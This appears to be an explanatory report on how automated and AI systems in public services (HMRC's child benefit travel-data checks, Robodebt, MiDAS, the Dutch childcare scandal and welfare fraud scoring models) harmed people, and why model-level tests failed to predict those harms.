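# Harms from AI systems in public services, and why model tests fail to predict them

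## What kinds of AI do public services use, and how are they tested?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI), along with simpler automated systems, to check benefit claims, recognise faces, identify children and patients at risk, and answer questions from the public. Testers usually run such a system on past cases whose answers they know and count its mistakes. This is useful, but it tests the model apart from the benefits office, police force or hospital that will use it. A system can do well in a trial and still harm many people in service.

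A recent example is British child benefit, which HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. In 2024 HMRC tested a new way to find claimants who had moved abroad, by comparing its records with flight data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The trial did better than HMRC's other child benefit checks. HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 people while it made enquiries and judged 61% of them ineligible, against 50% in the other checks. From August 2025 it ran the scheme on a larger scale and stopped payments to 23,794 people. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that 59% of them were eligible or had payroll records showing that they still worked in the UK. The equivalent figure for the trial was 46%. The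 comparison is rough, because during the rollout HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, a lower bar than in the trial.

### Five kinds of system

Nobody has a full list of the AI systems governments use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites records of 234 algorithms in Latin American public sectors alone, with little public information on which are in use. Such systems can conveniently be sorted by the job they do.

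The simplest kind is the automated rule, which people write in code, such as refusing a claim if income is above a certain figure. Florida's ACCESS platform applies rules like this to claims for public benefits. People disagree about whether such rules count as AI, and Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) don't take a side in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. The answer makes little difference to the study of harm, because some of the most serious failures in welfare involved no machine learning. Even if an expert can read a rule, claimants can lose money because it is badly written or has an effect nobody foresaw. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a rule refusing benefits after six months without work looks neutral but may shut out women on maternity leave.

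A risk score is a number that a model calculates from patterns in past cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its developers fitted a standard statistical formula to old child welfare records, and an auditor can see which facts about a family raise the score.

Matching systems compare one face or record with a large collection of others. Buenos Aires used one to look for fugitives by their faces, and the child benefit scheme used one to match travel records.

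Detection systems look for a condition in an image or sensor reading. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool that estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that a school can refer a child for a proper examination. About a dozen schools have used it.

Text generators write answers, summaries or drafts. New York City offered business owners a chatbot called MyCity to answer questions about local rules, and it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the error to a habit of trusting the model supplier's general test scores instead of testing the chatbot on the city's own law. Free text is also harder to mark right or wrong than a yes-or-no flag.

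Real systems often combine these jobs. The child benefit scheme, for example, matched records and then applied a fixed rule. Findings about one kind of system may not hold for another, but Rystrøm and colleagues judged that 41% of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support.

### From data to appeal

In this report, a public-service AI system means the model or rule together with the data, staff, procedures and appeals through which it affects people. The child benefit scheme had all of these parts.

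Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the records showed who intended to fly, including people who then cancelled or missed the plane. The records left out ferry and train journeys. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by road through Ireland looked as if they had never come back. The model was a simple match between these records and claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The threshold for action was an absence of 12 weeks, and the Home Office sent HMRC a flag for each claimant who exceeded it.

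A model test checks the model, the threshold and the flag, but only partly checks the data. Testing this scheme would have meant running the match on claimants whose whereabouts HMRC already knew and counting the errors. Cancelled flights would have shown up as errors if the known whereabouts came from a source other than travel records and the sample included enough people who had cancelled.

No model test covers the remaining links, the next of which was staff action. In the trial, experienced staff looked up each flagged person in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped those who still had a job in the UK. This removed 13% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

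HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each of these decisions. If so, they worked very fast, opening 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October 2025, by which time HMRC already knew that something was wrong.

The notice was a letter asking for proof of residence within a month. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area got a 14-page form with 73 questions, while the trial's form had 14 questions. HMRC had not tested the longer version. Anyone who did not reply lost the benefit. Claimants who disagreed with the outcome could first ask HMRC to reconsider, then appeal.

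At the end of October, HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, which cleared 5,327 people whose payments had already stopped. The check came after the flag, so a model test would have given the same result with or without it.

HMRC's trial was a live pilot, a limited deployment in which the outputs affect real cases. It covered the whole process from flight data to appeal, not just the model. But HMRC then changed that process by moving the payroll check and lengthening the letter. The Home Office data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

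### How to count right and wrong flags

Suppose that an agency runs a model over 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 have moved abroad without telling it. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present, is 10%. The invented results are these:

| | Moved abroad | Still resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

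The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The 90 flagged residents are false positives, people flagged who are not true cases. The false-positive rate is the share of all residents who are flagged, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

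The model is right about 890 people out of 1,000, but more than half of those it flags have done nothing wrong. Much confusion about these systems comes from mixing up the false-positive rate and precision. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, while precision is the share of flagged people who have done something wrong.

In HMRC's trial, too, the error rate depended on which group it was measured against. The Home Office ran its match on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC stopped paying 1,411 people whom it later found eligible, which is under 1% of the eligible people in the sample but 39% of the people whose payments it stopped. Before the rollout, HMRC had taken reassurance from a figure like the first, an estimate that the scheme would affect less than 1% of recipients.

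The 61% that made the trial a success is a precision, measured after the payroll check had removed some of the false positives. It may be too high. HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letters, and every enquiry was counted as either eligible or ineligible, so they must have been counted as ineligible, whatever their reasons for not answering. The trial could not measure the detection rate, because HMRC opened enquiries only on people the match had picked out and learned nothing about the claimants abroad it had missed.

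All three measures depend on the threshold. If the Home Office had flagged absences of six weeks, it would have caught more people who had moved, but also more who were on a long visit to relatives. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a high AUC puts people in roughly the right order, but most of the people it flags may still not be true cases. That depends on where the agency sets the threshold and on the base rate, since precision falls as true cases get rarer.

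### Testing the model and evaluating the system

When developers calculate these figures on past cases, they are running a model test, or component-level evaluation, which measures only the model's outputs. A system-level evaluation measures what happens to people and services when the whole system is in use. For child benefit, that would include how many eligible families lost money and for how long. HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring payments because its indicators tracked ineligible claims and savings instead.

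Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) also distinguish outputs from outcomes in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They argue that a model test leaves out who uses the system, for what purpose, under what oversight and on which population. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they are arguing for independent certification. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, also found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

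The US standards agency, NIST, tested seven applications from five organisations at three levels, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Model testing used a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing people used it for an ordinary purpose. NIST (2025) published example scores out of ten, where a higher score means more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, while an application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 and 4.29 respectively. These few results suggest that a model test can overstate or understate risk. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the field test also asked people for their impressions, which model testing could not do. Even field testing falls some way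 short of a system-level evaluation, because people trying out a meal planner do not risk losing a welfare benefit.

The developers of the school photograph tool had a promising model within two months, but then spent more than six further months getting approval and access to collect data in other schools. Wider use also depended on schools having qualified people to refer children to, since a correct flag doesn't help a child who can't be referred. Legara and colleagues therefore propose assessing the institution separately from the model before any wide rollout.

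### What counts as harm

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" that results from using an AI, algorithmic or automated system. It lists nine types of harm, some of which, such as environmental damage, have little to do with the work of a benefits office. In public services, the harms that matter most are lost income, wrongful arrest, missed or denied care, delay, and the work of proving that the system made an error.

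HMRC expected that work to be a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, but its standard request in the rollout was for return tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from the family doctor. It handled over 22,500 calls from people in the scheme. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC cited the low total as a sign that the effects were limited, but it paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and claimants who had already spent weeks gathering documents may not have wanted to gather more.

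Abercrombie and colleagues count a harm as "actual" when public sources explicitly state that it happened, and as "potential" when the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. This suits a large database of incidents, but it would count a harm as actual even if the only source were a newspaper's account of one side's story. A stricter standard separates harm that an inquiry, a court or a study has shown from harm that someone alleges.

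The wrongly suspended payments are firmly established, since the National Audit Office counted them from HMRC's records. The evidence on the Buenos Aires system is also firm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that court-ordered examinations documented searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, although the law limited the system to that list, and that the courts found the system unconstitutional. Individual stories usually have less evidence behind them. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family caught up in the scheme because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. This is a press account, but it fits the known fault with unused bookings.

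CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, but "linked" doesn't specify how much the match contributed to each. The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio combines documented facts with an unproven allegation. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. His lawsuit alleges that the detective relied only on the match. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest on that basis and let the suit go ahead, but Osorio must still prove that the detective did this.

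## What happened when welfare agencies automated debts and fraud accusations?

HMRC brought back its payroll check within about three months. Other welfare agencies kept faulty systems running for years, and used them not only to stop payments but also to demand money or accuse people of fraud. Courts and public inquiries have identified which step failed in some of these systems.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people, many of them wrongly, that they had to repay welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had declared to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, with the income their employers had declared to the tax office. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later described how the scheme worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times'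 *Report* (2023).

The law based each benefit payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. But employers told the tax office only the total they had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. DHS used a method called income averaging, which divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on unemployment benefit with no other income. They declare their income correctly and owe nothing. But if the employer reported the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefit.

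In 2016–17 a single person on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any of it. They lost 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut the benefit by A$75 plus A$447.60, or A$522.60. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$6,793.80, almost all the benefit the person received. DHS could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to about A$7,473, even though the person owed nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period their employer reported.

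For years before Robodebt, DHS had compared its records with tax data, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, asked the employer for exact payments. Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, and expected most to involve no staff. DHS sent people an income figure and told them to explain it online. If they did not reply or could not explain the difference, it averaged the figure and raised a debt. It did the same to people who confirmed the yearly total, without warning them how it would use their answer.

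Recipients therefore had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. DHS's own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that most debts would be based on averaging alone. They launched the full online scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

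The savings forecast had a separate flaw. Officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches meant a similar number of debts. But a mismatch did not always mean an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the largest mismatches each year and probably found most of the money. Large debts were therefore probably much rarer in the remaining files.

The government had many warnings. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. After the full launch DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, and by January 2017 the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The main association of welfare charities wrote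 to the minister to explain the effects of averaging, but ministers kept insisting that nothing had changed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, investigated the scheme in 2017. After examining its rules, the Ombudsman concluded that the debts it raised were accurate given the information available. The sums did follow from the data DHS held, but they were wrong for many people with uneven earnings. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

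Some recipients took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews welfare decisions. The tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS fixed those cases but did not appeal the rulings or change its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier for DHS to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

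Two cases in the Federal Court ended the practice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior lawyer, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, and on 19 November 2019 a minister announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

Australia's Robodebt scheme drove some people into severe debt and left others without food, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Mothers told the Robodebt Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare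 scheme* reports that the inquiry heard the scheme led to at least three suicides. The Commission concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

Counts of the victims range from 381,000 to more than 500,000, largely because they measure different things. The lowest figure is the number of people who had paid and received refunds, which totalled A$746 million. The New Daily (2023) reported that Bill Shorten, a government minister, put the number of victims at 433,000. The additional 50,000 or so presumably had their debts cancelled before they had paid anything. Other reports give similar figures. Mortgage Business reported that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and the BBC's estimate was more than 440,000 people. The prime minister, Albanese, gave a figure of more than 500,000 in *Final report of the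 Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* but did not explain it. It may include people who got a letter but no debt.

The best count of people with unlawful debts is probably about 433,000. This includes some people who had been overpaid, because the government cancelled every debt based on income averaging, whether or not the person owed anything. Nobody knows how many of them owed nothing.

A first class action, settled in 2020, brought A$112 million in compensation. Refunds and cancelled debts came to a further A$1.76 billion. The Commission then uncovered evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and the claimants' lawyers sought more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and a Federal Court judge approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800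 each. They should receive it before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such decisions, including how fair and usable they are for the people affected.

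### MiDAS

The US state of Michigan made much the same mistake, but it treated the resulting mismatch as fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency had run up a debt of US$3.8 billion to the federal government after the 2008 financial crisis, and the state's auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

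MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly across the weeks of the quarter, even if they had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this process in a lawsuit brought by claimants. Someone who earned US$6,500 early in a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned US$500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed benefits.

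The software flagged the mismatch and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with questions such as whether they had intentionally provided false information. Claimants had 10 days to reply, or 14 if they corresponded on paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found against them by default. Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Staff could intervene at most stages, but the software could also handle a case from start to finish without them. In another opinion in the same lawsuit, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described its method as a set of logic trees, which are chains of fixed if-then rules.

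Fraud in these cases meant intentional misrepresentation, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of intent. The questionnaires did not explain why MiDAS had flagged the person, according to a summary of a 2019 appeal court ruling published by the legal research service Midpage (2019). A finding of fraud ended the person's benefits at once and brought a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment, so someone told to repay US$1,000 could owe US$5,000. MiDAS also searched six years of older claims, so some people were accused of fraud over benefits they had received as early as 2007 (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*).

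The agency's first review covered 22,427 MiDAS fraud findings and reversed 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% error rate often attributed to MiDAS comes from this review. It is the share of those accusations that were wrong (a precision of 7%), not the share of claimants accused, and it applies only to findings that no human had previously reviewed.

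Later results were less extreme. In May 2017, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases reviewed so far that year. The agency finished in August, having reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Two accounts of the outcome seem to conflict. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the share reversed as 70%, while Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85%. A breakdown that Robert Charette published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 explains the difference:

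| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Accusations were wrong far less often when staff were involved, but 44% of those were still wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure how many errors they caught. A reversal cleared the person of fraud, though some people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

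The usual estimate is that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. This may be slightly high, since a lawyer for some of them expected a little over 35,000 to be entitled to reversals. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, according to Carr. Lawyers for claimants who challenged the accusations found that the agency had no evidence.

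The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months and much public criticism. A later settlement in federal court required the agency to review every fraud case the computer had generated, and to give people proper notice and a chance to respond, Bridge Michigan reported. The agency refunded US$20.8 million. In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a separate US$20 million settlement for losses such as foreclosures, but only about 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. It covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Many who had lost money earlier got refunds but no share of the settlement.

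### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax administration used machine learning, but much of the harm had other causes. The administration paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013, it used a risk model trained on correct and incorrect past applications to choose which new ones staff should examine. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model gave staff no explanation for a high score.

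One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax administration did not need that information to assess the risk. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this, for keeping old records of dual nationality, and for using nationality in searches for organised fraud.

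After an application was selected, a small error could be ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they could not show they had paid their full share, the tax administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and fallen €100 short on their share could have to repay all €10,000. The law did not clearly require this, but the tax administration read it that way, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019.

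Officials also pursued parents without using the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In one case in 2014, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families. Officials labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month. A broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), again found that all three branches of the state had failed.

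The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been harmed. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied. That total may include parents whom the model never flagged, because either the harsh repayment rules or officials' prejudice alone could be enough to qualify.

Neither inquiry measured how much of the harm the model caused. The model helped select which parents were scrutinized, and the use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. But the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debts, and it would have ruined parents even if the tax administration had picked them at random. A fairer model would therefore have spread the harm more evenly without necessarily reducing it much. The Council of State ended the all-or-nothing rule when it changed course in 2019, and the tax administration stopped using the model in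 2020.

### South Africa and Telangana

Automated checks can also keep people from getting a benefit. Since 2020, South Africa has paid a Social Relief of Distress grant to working-age adults with little or no income. About 8 million people now receive R370 (US$23) a month. Regulations from April 2022 made people apply online. The welfare agency uses software to search government databases for signs of other income, and asks banks how much money has come into the applicant's account. It refuses anyone who appears to receive more than R624 a month.

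In January 2025, High Court judge Twala ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that both checks were unreasonable and unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people could stay on them after their circumstances had changed. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the bank check counted any deposit as income, even a loan or money for someone else. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Rejected applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence.

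The judge also found that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury had argued that the checks prevented fraud and that no other method could prove people's income as reliably.

Nobody has established how many people the checks wrongly exclude. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 research estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs. The judge recorded the estimate as part of the campaigners' argument but made no finding on it. On appeal, the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of applicants' appeals had failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the 2022 regulations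 came in, but the government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so automation cannot account for the whole drop.

The ruling has not stopped the checks, because the government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the welfare agency's lawyer acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the records corrected. Appeals are a weak safeguard if applicants cannot submit new evidence, and the government had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow. The lawyer also argued that using staff to vet some 15 million people would lead to "administrative paralysis". *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November.

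In the Indian state of Telangana, errors arose when software matched records to the wrong person. The state's Samagra Vedika system links about 30 government databases, largely by comparing names and addresses, and officials have used it to decide who may hold a ration card for subsidised food. An Al Jazeera investigation in January 2024 described a widow who lost her card because the system had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name.

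Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, though not all because of Samagra Vedika. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in person. Al Jazeera found that officials had rechecked about 206,000 cases by that summer and judged 15,471 households (7.5%) eligible after all. The true number may be higher, since more than half of the requests for a recheck were still pending. The court's order gave people a way to recover their cards but did not end the use of the system. Amnesty International later tried to audit the matching software to measure how often it mistook one person for another, but could not get access to it.

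## Can a model that scores claimants for fraud be accurate and fair?

Public bodies kept using models to pick out suspicious claims after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Journalists and researchers have examined several of these models, and often found that the agency had never checked whether its model treated different groups fairly. Amsterdam did check its model, and it also tested its own staff for bias and let outsiders see the results. The model still failed in live use, and nobody has fully explained why.

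### Models that outsiders have examined

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for the code behind such systems, and only Rotterdam agreed to share it. It also handed over its list of 315 inputs, its own evaluations and, under threat of court action, the model itself.

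Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes a system Rotterdam used to score welfare claimants for fraud. The inputs included age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last romantic relationship and caseworkers' opinions of how well the person could influence others. The system discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts judged it little better than picking people at random. Rotterdam said it had never tested for this kind of bias. Outsiders with a copy of a model can work out what raises a person's score, but they also need records of what the investigations found to learn how many people the city investigated for no good reason.

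France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two versions that CNAF used between 2010 and 2018, and found that a low income or unemployment raised a family's score. CNAF would not release the version then in use, so the group could not tell whether it worked the same way. The group also could not tell from the old code how often the agency picked out families who had done nothing wrong. Campaigners have since taken CNAF to court, arguing that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

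Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate over benefits for days spent at home with a sick child, and refused to release it. In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners instead obtained data from a government inspectorate on about 6,000 people investigated in 2017. They reported that the model had disproportionately picked out women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. They never saw the model, so they could not say which inputs were responsible. Their data also covered only one year.

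The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, used a much simpler system to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address, giving higher scores to those who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. The developers relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, and DUO never evaluated the result. Investigators could visit students' homes unannounced and question the neighbours.

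*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses DUO's data on nearly 250,000 students who received a grant in 2014. The data did not include each student's origins. The researchers used software to group students with similar characteristics and find groups with unusual scores. DUO's system had rated 50% of students in one group as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. Official statistics gave the number of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. The researchers used these totals to estimate that such students made up 41% of the first group, compared with 10% and 17% of the others.

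Three neutral-looking facts were therefore enough to single out an ethnic minority. The audit could not show how often a high score was wrong, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications, in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there could demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, which could delay money that people badly needed. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to replace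 the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. One employee there checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision.

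The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the model learned to predict which cases staff had labelled "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's paperwork, the model could learn to do the same. Second, the cases were not typical applications, because staff had chosen them for looking suspicious. More than half of the cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

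### Four measures of fairness

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports results for its first model, broken down by nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives them as percentages. Scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group and rounded, they are:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 353 |
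| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

These counts give four different measures of whether the model treats the two groups equally.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 346 of 1,000 = 35% | 530 of 1,000 = 53% |
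| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who are not worth investigating | 137 of 346 = 40% | 177 of 530 = 33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 137 of 1,000 = 14% | 177 of 1,000 = 18% |
| False-positive rate | Share of people not worth investigating whom the model flags anyway | 137 of 530 = 26% | 177 of 403 = 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate (100% minus precision), because a flag against a Dutch applicant is more likely to be wrong. The measures give different results because a larger share of the non-Dutch group was labelled worth investigating, 60% against 47%. No realistic model can satisfy every measure at once when groups differ in this way.

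Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness. An investigation is unpleasant for someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on efficiency.

But the choice protects applicants less than it seems to, because the false positive share is calculated over everyone in the group, including people who do deserve an investigation. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. The model would then be perfectly fair by this measure. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would still have a 34% chance of being flagged (137 of 403), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

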